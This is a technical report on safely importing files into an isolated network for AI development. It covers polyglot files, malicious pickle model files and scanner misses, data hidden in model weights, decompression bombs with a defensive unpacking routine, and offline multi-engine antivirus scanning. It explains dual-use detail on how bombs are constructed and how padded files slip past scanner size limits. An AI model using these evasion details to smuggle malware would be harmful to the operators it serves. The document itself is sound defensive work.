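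To find out whether attackers use polyglots, the team searched threat reports between November 2022 and January 2023. They found 15 attack chains and obtained 30 distinct samples. In 16 samples, the visible format was an image. Ten were Windows programs with an HTA hidden inside, three were Windows installers with a hidden Java program, and one was a Windows help file. An allowlist without programs, installers and help files would have refused those 14 even if nobody had noticed the hidden part. A valid signature doesn't rule out hidden content, because for at least two years an attacker could append a Java program to a signed installer and Windows would still accept the signature.

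Images are harder to deal with because most allowlists include them. In one attack that Koch and colleagues link to North Korea's Lazarus group, the victim opens a Word document and its macro saves a PNG. The macro converts the PNG to BMP, an uncompressed image format, which decompresses a script hidden in the picture data. The macro then runs the BMP as an HTML application (HTA), and the script installs a program that gives the attackers access to the computer.

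The team wrote a tool that makes polyglots like those in the reports and used its output to train a neural network, PolyConv. On their test files, PolyConv reached an F1 of 99.2% at telling polyglots from ordinary files and 99.5% at naming the formats inside. The best existing tools scored 93.3% and 83.7%. On the first task, the existing tools' errors were mostly missed polyglots rather than false alarms.

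These scores are a poor guide to performance on real traffic, which is almost all ordinary files. The test set held 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files, so a program that called every file a polyglot would be right 95.5% of the time and have an F1 of about 98%. Anyone considering PolyConv should first measure its false alarms on a sample of their own imports. The team also warns that it may fail on formats missing from its training data, such as Office documents, and on files too large for the model to read whole.

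A sanitizer called ImSan offers a simpler remedy for images. It loads an image into Pillow, a Python imaging library, and writes the picture to a new file without metadata. This removes anything before, after or between the parts of the picture. Its developers ran ImSan on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots, inspected the results by hand, and found all of them disarmed. Detection rules they wrote for the same purpose caught only 82%.

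There were no failures in 392 attempts, so the true failure rate for polyglots of this kind is probably below 1%, but the samples came from the team's own generator. The Lazarus trick of storing a script as picture data might well survive a tool that copies every pixel exactly. Pillow can have exploitable bugs too, so Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan on an isolated machine. They recommend rebuilding every format that a tool can rebuild reliably, and training detectors for the rest.

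### Programs and source code

Rebuilding doesn't help with files that are meant to be run. Source code is plain text, so it passes every test for text, and malicious code compiles like any other code. A tool could reformat the code and remove the comments, but the program would behave the same way.

The import route therefore has to rely on where the code came from and who has read it. The allowlist can name particular projects and versions instead of admitting "Python code" in general. For each new version, someone other than the person who requested it can read the changes since the last approved one. Importing source code and compiling it inside the isolated network avoids trusting someone else's compiled file, but installing a package can still run scripts that the package supplies.

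*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from December 2022 in which attackers uploaded a malicious version of torchtriton, a component that the AI framework PyTorch depends on, to the main public index of Python packages. Developers who installed a test version of PyTorch at the time could get the malicious package automatically. Comparing the package's hash with a list from PyTorch's developers would have exposed the substitute.

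### Pickle files and safetensors

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, so it should be easy to make safe unless it is saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Many developers use pickle for model checkpoints. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

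A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Many instructions create ordinary values, such as a number or a list. Others import a named Python function and call it. Restoring complicated objects requires these calls. For example, a library can save the name of its own loading function together with the location of the weights, and the interpreter calls that function when someone opens the model. But the interpreter will call almost any function the file names. If an attacker makes the file name a function that runs operating-system commands, the attacker's command runs while the model is loading.

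Scanners for pickle files mostly use denylists of functions that no model should call. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic. ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed 9 of them (10.7%), and ModelTracer missed 40 (47.6%). Some of the models called harmful functions that weren't on the list, and others fetched the harmful part only when they were loaded.

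*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identifies 22 ways five AI frameworks can end up loading a pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents further attacks that get past model scanners. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle is safe, and a kiosk shouldn't admit a pickle because it passed.

An allowlist of functions works better. PyTorch's default loader has used one since version 2.6, released in January 2025. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, that loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes each AI library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models too, and refused 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still be able to build an attack from permitted functions, though the team knew of no such attack on models.

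Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, contains no instructions. A header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, and the weights follow. A validator can check that every position lies inside the file and that each array's length matches its shape. The format also forbids gaps between arrays, which leaves little room for a polyglot.

Converting a pickle to safetensors confines the danger to one machine. Somebody still has to open the pickle once, and should do so on a disposable computer outside the isolated environment, using the restricted loader. An attack in the pickle could take over that computer and write arbitrary data to the output, so a second computer validates the output and rejects anything that isn't a well-formed safetensors file. The attacker could still change the model's weights, but couldn't get a program to run just because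 someone inside loads the file.

Many repositories offer both formats, and fine-tuned models sometimes come with an extra pickle file of training settings, so staff should import only the files they need rather than the whole repository. Some models also need their own Python code, which needs the same review as any other source code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) stresses the need to verify a model's performance after conversion. The simplest test is to give the original and converted models the same inputs and compare the outputs, again outside the isolated environment.

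### Data hidden in model weights

A valid safetensors file can still have data hidden in the model's weights. Many models store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits. Changing the lowest of those 23 bits barely affects the weight's value. In an example from *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023), replacing the lowest eight bits of a weight of about 0.008 changes it by at most 0.00000024. An attacker who uses only the lowest four bits of each weight can hide about 20 megabytes in ResNet-101, an image classifier with some 42 million suitable weights. The hidden data does nothing until another program extracts it.

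Dubin hid ransomware in seven image classifiers, then tried to disarm them without first checking for malware. He either randomized the lowest one to ten bits of each weight or quantized the weights by rounding them to 8-bit numbers. Either treatment prevented the ransomware from being extracted. Randomizing all 23 fraction bits also worked, but it ruined most of the models.

The milder treatments changed the accuracy of six uninfected models by less than 0.05 percentage points. The accuracy of the seventh, VGG19, fell from 74.2% to 70.1%. The drop was almost the same whether Dubin changed one low bit per weight or ten, so an error in the original accuracy figure seems more likely than his conclusion that this model is unusually sensitive.

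Changing only some of the bits at random may not destroy hidden data, because an attacker can use error-correcting codes, which let a scratched CD play, to recover it from the bits that survive. Foundjem and colleagues therefore overwrite all of the lowest 19 bits with a pattern that doesn't depend on their previous values, so no code can recover data hidden entirely in those bits.

The tests covered four language and image models of 86 to 125 million weights, and attackers who repeated the data, shuffled it or added error-correcting codes. After the overwrite, about half of the extracted bits matched the original, no better than guessing. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A simpler fixed pattern and 8-bit quantization removed the data about as well but altered the weights more. Adding random noise was much less reliable, leaving about 69% of the bits correct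 on average.

The guarantee covers only the bits that the tool overwrites. By default it skips the embedding layers, which turn the input into numbers, and the final classifier, so data hidden there would survive. Foundjem and colleagues also haven't shown how well models with 16-bit weights work after the treatment. Many large models use such weights, which have far fewer spare digits to hide data in or to overwrite.

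*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) presents another way to hide data, which rearranges a neural network while barely affecting what it does. Quantization destroys the hidden data, and so does pruning, which removes less important weights. The data hidden in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) is harder to destroy. That attack encodes stolen medical scans as values that look like ordinary weights, and light sanitization blurs the scans but leaves them recoverable. The attack is meant to smuggle data out, and a program hidden the same way would tolerate such damage much less well than a picture, since one wrong byte can stop it from running.

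Refusing pickles and unreviewed code matters more than cleaning weights, because data hidden in weights needs a program to extract it. But the overwrite that cleans the weights took Foundjem and colleagues only 54 milliseconds per model, so an import route that already converts 32-bit models to safetensors could add it with little delay, provided that someone tests the model afterwards.

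## Unpacking archives without running out of resources

An archive, such as a ZIP file, packs many files into one and usually compresses them. Compression changes the bytes, so an antivirus engine searching for a known sequence won't find it in the packed file. A type check shows only that the file is a ZIP. The import route therefore has to open an archive before it can check the files inside. The same is true of Word documents, Java programs and Android apps, which are ZIP archives with different extensions.

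Opening an archive is risky because the sender decides how much data comes out. A decompression bomb exploits this to fill the disk or memory of the machine that unpacks it.

### How a few bytes stand for many

Most ZIP files use a compression method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with short instructions of the form "go back this far and copy this many bytes". One instruction can produce at most 258 bytes. The shortest instruction takes two bits, one for the distance and one for the length, so a single byte can hold four instructions and produce at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes. *Technical Details*, part of the documentation for the widely used DEFLATE library zlib, derives this limit. In a test, zlib compressed 50 megabytes of zeros to about 49 kilobytes, which is close to the limit. Ordinary data usually shrinks by a factor of two to five.

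The compressed zeros consist of the same instruction repeated many times, so putting the ZIP inside another ZIP compresses it again and raises the maximum compression ratio to 1,032 × 1,032, or about 1.07 million to one. A third layer raises it to about 1.1 billion to one.

The best-known nested bomb, 42.zip, is 42,374 bytes long. *A better zip bomb* (David Fifield, 2019) reports that it expands to 0.6 megabytes after one round of unpacking, but to 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacks all six layers. Most unzip programs open only the outer layer, so 42.zip doesn't harm them. An import route is more exposed because it has to open every layer to check the contents. Fifield also lists a 440-byte ZIP that contains a copy of itself, so a program that unpacks every nested archive will never finish.

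### Fifield's single-layer bomb

Fifield found a way past the 1,032 limit without nesting. A ZIP file ends with a directory that lists its contents. Each directory entry points to a short header earlier in the file, which is followed by the compressed data. Fifield made one block of highly compressed data, the "kernel", and had many entries share it. If a 1,000-byte kernel expands to a megabyte, each further entry adds 47 bytes to the ZIP file and another megabyte to the unpacked output.

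In the simplest version, all the entries point to the same header, which can hold only one file name. Some unpackers detect that the other entries' names don't match it and stop. Fifield therefore gave each entry its own header and placed the headers one after another in front of the kernel. The first entry's data then has to include all the later headers as well as the kernel. DEFLATE permits this because a five-byte marker can tell the unpacker to copy the next n bytes unchanged. With a marker in front of each later header, the unpacker copies those headers into the output before it reaches the kernel.

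The output grows with the square of the archive's size. Ignoring file names, each entry costs about 81 bytes: 46 in the directory, 30 for its header and 5 for the marker. An archive of X bytes with N entries leaves X − 81N bytes for the kernel, so the output is roughly

1,032 × N × (X − 81N).

This is largest, at about 3.2 × X², when the entries take up half the archive (N = X/162). For an archive the size of 42.zip, the formula gives 5.7 gigabytes. Fifield's actual file produces slightly less because the names take up space.

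| File | Size | After one round of unpacking | After unpacking every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 KB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 PB |
| Fifield's small bomb | 42 KB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Fifield's large bomb | 9.9 MB | 281 TB | 281 TB |
| Fifield's bomb in Zip64, an extended ZIP format | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 4.5 PB |

The large bomb has 65,534 entries and expands to about 28 million times its original size. A machine that writes one gigabyte per second would need more than three days to unpack it.

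Böck (2019) reported in *clamav* that Fifield's samples also caused extreme processor load and very long scans in ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan didn't stop the load.

Mark Adler, who co-wrote zlib, soon wrote a fix for the standard Unix unzip program. The patched program keeps a list of the byte ranges that earlier entries have used and rejects the archive if a new entry overlaps any of them (Adler, 2019, *Detect and reject a zip bomb using overlapped entries*). Python's ZIP module accepted these bombs until 2024, according to *CVE-2024-0450* (NVD, 2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

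The overlap check has also rejected harmless files. Debian's *[SECURITY] [DLA 1846-2] unzip regression update* describes a file in Firefox that has its directory at the start instead of the end. The new check flagged it as a zip bomb, so Firefox could no longer be built from source on Debian. Verver's *Large ZIP files trigger spurious possible zip bomb errors* (2025) traces another false alarm to optional records that can follow each compressed entry. Anyone adopting an overlap check should first test it on a few hundred archives from their regular suppliers.

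### Images, XML and data files

Some files expand only when a program reads them, after unpacking. Limits on unpacked file size don't catch these files, so every later tool that opens them needs its own limits.

An image header declares the picture's width and height, and many programs reserve memory for a picture of that size. At three bytes per pixel, a picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 gigabytes. PNG compresses data with DEFLATE, so an all-black picture of that size fits in a file of about 7.3 megabytes. *Limits*, part of the documentation for the Python imaging library Pillow, puts the largest size a header can declare at 2<sup>31</sup> pixels in each direction.

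The defense is to multiply width by height before decoding and refuse any image above a set number of pixels. Pillow gives a warning above its threshold and an error at twice the threshold. An automated import route should treat the warning as an error, since nobody is there to read it. Large, legitimate images, such as a detailed scan of an 1875 map, can also trigger the warning.

XML, the text format inside Word documents and SVG images, lets a file define abbreviations called entities. In the "billion laughs" attack, one entity stands for the word "lol", the next for ten copies of the first, and so on through nine levels. A file of less than a kilobyte then expands to a billion copies, or three gigabytes. Documents and datasets rarely need their own entities, so the XML parser can reject files that define them.

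Parquet, the compressed table format common in training data, is also vulnerable. Mühleisen (2024), in *42.parquet*, built a valid 42-kilobyte Parquet file that represents 622 trillion numbers and would fill more than 4 petabytes of memory. It starts with a dictionary containing a single number and an instruction to repeat that number 2<sup>31</sup> − 1 times, the longest run allowed, which together take 133 bytes. Each further repeat instruction adds 31 bytes to the file and about two billion values to the table. Mühleisen used 1,000 of these instructions, then listed 290 sections of the table that all point to the same bytes, much as Fifield's entries share a kernel.

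A tool that rebuilds a Parquet file by rewriting the table would try to write all 622 trillion values. It should instead read the table in small batches, count the decoded bytes and stop at a limit. It can also refuse tables whose sections share the same bytes, but an attacker could still use long runs of a repeated value, which don't need shared bytes.

Other compression methods have much higher maximum compression ratios than DEFLATE. Zstandard (zstd), a newer method common for datasets, can store 128 kilobytes of one repeated byte in four bytes, a ratio of 32,768 to one. Zstandard files also specify how much memory the reader must set aside, and that amount needs a separate cap. For bzip2, an older method that some ZIP programs support, Fifield measured a maximum ratio of about 1.4 million to one.

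### A safe unpacking routine

The routine below counts the bytes that actually come out of an archive. Checking the total size declared in the archive's directory isn't enough, because an attacker can write any numbers there. The routine's limits are starting values for a kiosk with a few hundred gigabytes of scratch space.

```
LIMITS for one delivered file and everything inside it
    MAX_TOTAL = 50 GB      all output, from every layer
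    MAX_RATIO = 100        all output ÷ size of delivered file
    FREE      = 100 MB     output allowed before the ratio counts
    MAX_DEPTH = 5          layers of archives
    MAX_FILES = 100,000
    MAX_TIME  = 10 minutes

check(delivered_file):
    total = 0;  files = 0;  start the clock
    unpack(delivered_file, new empty folder, depth = 1)
    send the unpacked files to the next check

unpack(archive, folder, depth):
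    if depth > MAX_DEPTH: STOP

    # First pass: read the directory, decompress nothing
    used = [byte range of the directory itself]
    for each entry in the directory:
        files = files + 1
        if files > MAX_FILES: STOP
        if entry is encrypted and staff have no key: STOP
        if entry is a link or a device: STOP
        target = full path of folder + entry name
        if target is outside folder: STOP
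        if target matches an earlier target: STOP
        range = start of entry's header to end of its data
        if range overlaps anything in used: STOP
        add range to used

    # Second pass: decompress in small pieces
    for each entry in the directory:
        written = 0
        while entry has data left:
            piece = next 64 KB of output, reading only within range
            written = written + length of piece
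            total   = total + length of piece
            if total > MAX_TOTAL: STOP
            if total > FREE and
               total > MAX_RATIO × size of delivered_file: STOP
            if clock > MAX_TIME: STOP
            write piece to target
        if written differs from entry's declared size: STOP
        if the new file's type is not on the allowlist: STOP
        if the new file is an archive:
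            unpack(new file, new empty folder, depth + 1)

STOP:
    end the whole job and delete its output
    quarantine delivered_file
    log the broken limit and alert staff
```

The path check prevents an archive from writing outside its folder. For example, an entry named "../../startup/run.sh" can make an unpacker that doesn't check paths go up two folders and put a script where the computer will run it at the next start. Links can have the same effect. One entry creates a link called "data" that points to a system folder, and the next writes a file to "data/settings", which ends up in the system folder. The comparison with earlier targets should ignore case, because some disks treat "A" and "a" as the same name, so the second file would overwrite the first.

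The byte and file counters cover all layers together. If each archive had its own ratio limit of 100, three nested layers at 90 to one would each pass but together expand the data 729,000 times. A limit for the whole drive is also useful, because a 64-gigabyte stick can hold a hundred archives of 490 megabytes. If each expands to 49 gigabytes, they produce 4.9 terabytes without exceeding any of the limits above.

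The routine can't check its limits while the decompression software is stuck or reserving memory. Fifield recommends running the unpacker in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space from outside. The sandbox also helps if the unpacker has a memory-corruption flaw.

Fifield also warns against putting the overlap check in a separate program that runs before the unpacker. The ZIP format has no single agreed way to find the directory, so two programs may find different directories in the same file and read different contents from it. For the same reason, the import route should pass on the unpacked files and leave the original archive outside. If staff need an archive inside the isolated environment, the kiosk can pack a new one from the approved files.

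### Three archives and the limits

Suppose a supplier delivers a 2-gigabyte ZIP with 40,000 text files, and the kiosk unpacks 200 megabytes per second. The files expand to 8 gigabytes in 40 seconds. The expansion ratio is 4, the archive has only one layer, and every count is well below its limit, so the files go on to the next check.

The next file is Fifield's large bomb. Its 65,534 entries are within the file limit, but the second entry overlaps the first, so the routine stops before writing anything. If a bug had disabled the overlap check, the ratio limit would have stopped the job at 989 megabytes, after about five seconds. Without either check, the job would have run for just over four minutes and stopped at 50 gigabytes.

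42.zip has no overlapping entries, and its first layer expands by a factor of only 13. The routine opens the nested archives layer by layer and stops at the sixth, which exceeds the depth limit.

### What to do when a file exceeds a limit

ClamAV has similar limits but behaves very differently when a scan reaches one. Its manual page for settings, *clamd.conf*, lists the defaults: 120 seconds per scan, 100 megabytes per file, 400 megabytes of data per delivered file including its contents, 17 layers and 10,000 files. Files above the size limit are "skipped and assumed clean", according to ClamAV's *Scanning*. The openSUSE edition of ClamAV's *clamscan* likewise warns that scanning stops at the limit and the file gets the result "OK".

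An attacker can exploit this by adding zeros to the end of a small malicious program until it reaches 101 megabytes, which usually doesn't stop it from running. Inside a ZIP, the zeros shrink to about 100 kilobytes. A scanner with the default settings would skip the program because it is too large, and a kiosk that relied on the "OK" would let it through.

ClamAV has an option, AlertExceedsMax, that reports such files, but it is off by default. Its description mentions only the limits on file size, total data and depth, so operators who turn it on should test the limits on time and number of files separately, using a harmless archive of 10,001 small files and one that takes more than two minutes to scan. The alert appears as a detection named "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". It means only that the scan was incomplete, so the kiosk should log it separately from real malware.

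Raising the limits helps up to a point, but ClamAV can't scan files larger than 2 gigabytes. Many model files and dataset archives are larger than that. The import route can unpack the archives itself and give ClamAV the individual files, but a single 10-gigabyte weights file will still need other checks.

Like ClamAV, a virus-scanning feature that Oracle describes for shared files lets large files through. By default, it doesn't scan files over 1 gigabyte but still lets users open them. Oracle reasons that such large files are unlikely to be programs, but advises sites with stricter security needs to consider turning this default off and raising the size limit. The default is defensible for an office file server, where a blocked database could stop people from working, but it is a poor choice for an isolated environment, because the sender can make any program large enough to escape the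 scan.

The gateway rules of the Australian Signals Directorate and GCSB are stricter and call for blocking such files. The job should stop as soon as the archive exceeds a limit and release none of the files already unpacked. Otherwise, part of a dataset could enter the network without anyone noticing that the rest is missing. The kiosk also shouldn't retry the archive automatically, because a bomb would tie up the machine each time.

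### Harmless data that compresses extremely well

Harmless archives can also exceed the limits, because some ordinary data is very repetitive. Server logs repeat the same phrases on every line, and tables may have columns with the same value in every row. Image datasets often come with masks, which are pictures that mark an object's outline and are otherwise black. An uncompressed mask of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels at one byte each takes up 16 megabytes, and a ZIP may shrink it to about 20 kilobytes. A folder of such masks could easily exceed a ratio limit of 100. Masks saved as PNGs wouldn't, because they are already compressed and barely grow when unzipped.

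A ZIP that uses only DEFLATE and contains no other archives cannot exceed a compression ratio of 1,032 unless its entries share data, so a limit of 1,032 would never block a legitimate archive of this kind. A limit of 100 catches bombs sooner but blocks some good files. The limit on total unpacked size protects the disk in either case, so operators who regularly import uncompressed masks or logs can raise the ratio limit for those deliveries with little risk.

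A sensible ratio limit is two or three times the highest ratio found when unpacking a few dozen past deliveries from each source. A ratio limit is of little use for Parquet, because one column of identical values can exceed any reasonable limit, so a cap on the decoded size works better.

The supplier can also state the unpacked size and the number of files in advance, in the same signed message as the hashes. The kiosk then reserves that much space and stops unpacking if the output exceeds either figure by more than a small margin. A dishonest supplier can declare a huge size, but staff will see it before unpacking starts. If they decide an unusual delivery is genuine, they should raise the limits for that delivery alone and unpack it on a separate machine, so that a mistake doesn't hold up everyone else's files.

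### Encrypted archives

Encryption prevents every check on an archive's contents. A standard encrypted ZIP leaves the file names readable, but they don't prove what the files contain. ClamAV can report encrypted archives and documents, but this option is also off by default, so a password-protected ZIP containing malware may be reported as clean. Some bombs are encrypted too. Fifield mentions a newer version of 42.zip that needs a password.

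The supplier should send the password separately from the archive, and an attendant should enter it at the kiosk. The decrypted contents then go through the same limits and checks as any other files. The routine tests each entry because one archive can contain both encrypted and ordinary entries, and an encrypted archive may be nested several layers deep. If nobody can supply the password, the archive does not enter the network.

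Some suppliers may not want the kiosk's staff to see sensitive data, such as medical records. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a dedicated system that decrypts such files in a suitably secure place before the usual checks. An AI developer could set up a second kiosk that only a few cleared people may use.

GCSB says that some organizations let encrypted content through the boundary and decrypt it later, and that they should then run all the checks after decryption. In an isolated network, this would mean opening an unchecked file on a machine inside the network. A decompression bomb or exploit in the file could then harm that machine, so decrypting outside the network is much safer.

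## Scanning with several antivirus engines

Once the archives are open, the kiosk scans each file with several antivirus engines. An engine is the part of an antivirus product that examines a file and returns a verdict. Many vendors license their engines separately, so one kiosk can run several side by side.

### How one engine reaches a verdict

An engine combines several methods, usually starting with the one that takes the least computation. Suppose the file is ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and then displays a demand for payment.

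The engine computes the file's hash and looks it up in a list of known malware. The lookup is fast and a match is almost never wrong, but changing one letter of the payment demand changes the hash. A pattern signature can still match after such an edit. It describes a sequence of bytes that the vendor's analysts found in the ransomware, such as part of its encryption routine, and it can allow some of those bytes to vary.

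Attackers hide the pattern with a packer, which compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it starts. Many engines therefore use emulation. They run the program's first instructions on a simulated processor, let the program unpack itself there, and search the simulated memory for the pattern. An engine can spend only a short time on each file, so a program that starts with a long, pointless calculation may not unpack itself before the emulation stops.

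Heuristics are rules about suspicious traits. A PDF might get points for running JavaScript as soon as it opens and more points for having no readable text, and the engine reports the file if its total exceeds a set limit. Such rules can catch malware that no analyst has seen, but they also flag harmless files more often.

A learned classifier derives its rules from examples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing such classifiers. Its software converts each Windows program into 2,568 numbers that record properties such as its size, its digital signature and how often certain strings appear. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the classifier released with the collection detects 94.48% of the malicious test files when set to flag 1% of the harmless ones. At that setting,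 a delivery of 40,000 harmless files would produce 400 false alarms.

With cloud lookup, the engine sends the file's hash, and sometimes the file itself, to the vendor's servers. The servers report whether the file is known to be malicious or harmless, and may run larger classifiers on it.

### What an offline station loses

An offline antivirus engine can still use its stored signatures, heuristics, emulator and any classifier small enough to run locally. It loses cloud lookup, which has the newest signatures and prevents some false alarms by recognizing known harmless files. Vendors keep some of their detection on their own servers partly to stop malware authors from adapting to it quickly.

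The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives measured the difference in March 2026. For AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), it scanned 10,000 malware samples with 20 Windows consumer products, both offline and online. It then ran the samples that a product's scans had missed, to see whether the product would stop them in action. These are some of the results:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped by any means | False alarms |
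|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.94% | 4 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 99.93% | 16 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, the products missed 3.2% of the malware online and 8.8% offline. McAfee's miss rate rose from 0.8% to 13.9% offline, while ESET's barely changed. The offline results are the relevant ones for a disconnected kiosk. The 99.79% average was measured with cloud access and includes malware that the products stopped only after it had started running.

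Even the offline figures are probably optimistic for an import route. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and installed the latest updates in early March, so vendors had about a month to add detection for them. It also chose malware that was common among ordinary users, not programs written for a single target. But it removed some samples that every product had detected, which made the test slightly harder. The false alarms are hard to convert into a rate because the report doesn't give the number of clean files. AV-Comparatives also notes that products can raise more false alarms offline.

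Online tests with few samples are even less useful to a kiosk buyer. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used 200 test cases and gave products access to their cloud services. A product that stopped all 200 could still have a true miss rate of about 1.5%.

AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) describes a separate test, run in January 2026, on Windows 10 machines that are never online. Testers delivered malicious programs to the machines on removable media. Some programs had a valid signature made with a leaked certificate, and others used a trusted program to load a malicious library. To pass, a product had to block every attack as it started and still let a legitimate update install from a USB stick. Two products passed. Because the test doesn't measure file scanning, it is more relevant to choosing protection for the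 machines inside the isolated network, where that protection could stop a program that the kiosk missed.

Without cloud access, some operators may be tempted to upload doubtful files to VirusTotal from an office computer. VirusTotal shares uploaded files, and *EMBER2024* includes code that lets people with suitable access download the original files from VirusTotal. Looking up only a file's hash doesn't reveal its contents, but it still reveals to the service that someone has the file.

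### Bringing in signature updates

Before buying an engine, operators should check that the vendor supplies complete update packages for offline use and that the license doesn't need to contact a server. A daily routine could look like this:

1. A connected computer, used for nothing else, downloads each vendor's package and verifies its digital signature.
2. Staff carry the packages over on a write-once disc, or a data diode sends them.
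3. A spare kiosk verifies the signatures again and installs the packages.
4. The spare kiosk scans a few thousand known clean files and the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-byte file that antivirus products detect by agreement.
5. If the engine detects the test file and raises no new alarms on the clean files, staff update the other kiosks and log the version.

The fourth step catches damaged updates, which can leave an engine running but detecting nothing, and faulty updates, which can flag a common system file and send every software delivery that day into quarantine. The previous package should stay on the spare kiosk so that staff can go back to it.

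A kiosk connected to an update server doesn't need someone to bring it updates every day, but its antivirus engines usually still can't look files up in their vendors' cloud services, because the server only passes on update packages.

### Combining the verdicts

In multi-engine scanning, every engine gets the same copy of the file and returns one of three results: malicious, nothing found, or unable to scan. If an engine times out, the result counts as "unable to scan" and the kiosk should quarantine the file, as it does with an archive that exceeds a limit.

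For completed scans, the simplest rule is to block a file if any engine flags it. A threshold rule blocks the file only if at least a set number of engines flag it, such as two out of five.

The argument for adding engines is that a malicious file gets through only if every engine misses it. If each engine misses a share *m* of malicious files, and the misses are independent, meaning that a file missed by one engine is no more likely to escape the others, then *n* engines together miss a share *m*<sup>*n*</sup>. Five engines that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one malicious file in 100,000.

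But misses aren't independent if some malware is new to everyone. Suppose that 5% of the malicious files are unknown to all five engines, and call this share *c*. Each engine still misses 10% in total, so among the other 95% of files it misses (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The joint miss rate under the any-alarm rule is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × [(*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)]<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0500004.

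The five engines together miss 5% of the malicious files, 5,000 times as many as they would if their misses were independent. Adding more engines would not lower this rate.

If an alarm from any one engine is enough to flag a file, adding engines increases false alarms. If each engine wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless files, independently of the others, *n* engines together flag 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> of them. With *f* = 0.1%, that is 0.5% for five engines and 2% for twenty. For a delivery of 40,000 harmless files, one engine would give 40 false alarms, five would give about 200 and twenty about 790. The total is lower if the engines tend to flag the same harmless files.

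The table gives the results per 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious files, using the same rates.

| Rule | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed if misses are independent | Malware missed if 5% is new to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two engines, any alarm | 20 | 100 | 526 |
| Five engines, any alarm | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Five engines, at least two alarms | 0.1 | 4.6 | 500 |
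| Twenty engines, any alarm | 198 | almost 0 | 500 |

One vendor often recognizes new malware days before the others. During that time only its engine raises an alarm, so a rule requiring two alarms would let the malware through. The calculation here leaves out this delay because it assumes that each malicious file is either new to every engine or equally easy for all of them to detect. Under that assumption, requiring two alarms removes nearly all the false alarms and misses almost no additional malware.

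An isolated environment should therefore quarantine a file on any alarm and use the number of alarms to decide which files reviewers look at first. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, notes that one or two alarms on VirusTotal may be false, while eight or more are far more likely to be real. VirusTotal uses dozens of engines, so those numbers don't apply to a kiosk with five. *Maat* (2020) warns that the best threshold may shift whenever VirusTotal changes its engines, and the same could happen after a kiosk replaces one of its own.

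### How far real engines agree

How much malware all the engines miss depends on how similar they are. Some products sold under different names use the same engine. *MalDICT* (2023) counted 11 products in its VirusTotal data that used Bitdefender's engine to some degree. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE also used Bitdefender's engine, F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV used Avira's, and AVG and Norton used Avast's. The 20 products therefore contained at most 13 different main engines. Avast, AVG and Norton had identical scores in every column, including nine false alarms each. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (September 2025) listed the same groups, except for Fortect.

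Engines from unrelated companies can also change their verdicts in similar ways. In one project, researchers had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year. They found groups of engines whose verdicts were almost identical over time, including a group of six around Bitdefender. They concluded from the order in which engines changed their verdicts that some vendors were following others. But two vendors that react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds would produce the same sequence.

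*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) analyzed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and found that copying and other direct links explain less of the agreement between engines than researchers had assumed. Between January and February 2009, when 14 engines left the service, the average agreement between two engines rose from 58% to 68% of files. At other times, agreement changed sharply even though the set of engines stayed the same, so two engines that complemented each other two years ago may no longer do so.

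Some antivirus engines overlap little in the malware they detect. *An Analysis of Android Malware* examined 2.47 million malicious apps and found that no more than 52% of them were flagged by both engines in any pair. This partly reflects poor detection of Android malware in general, but it also leaves many malicious apps for an additional engine to catch.

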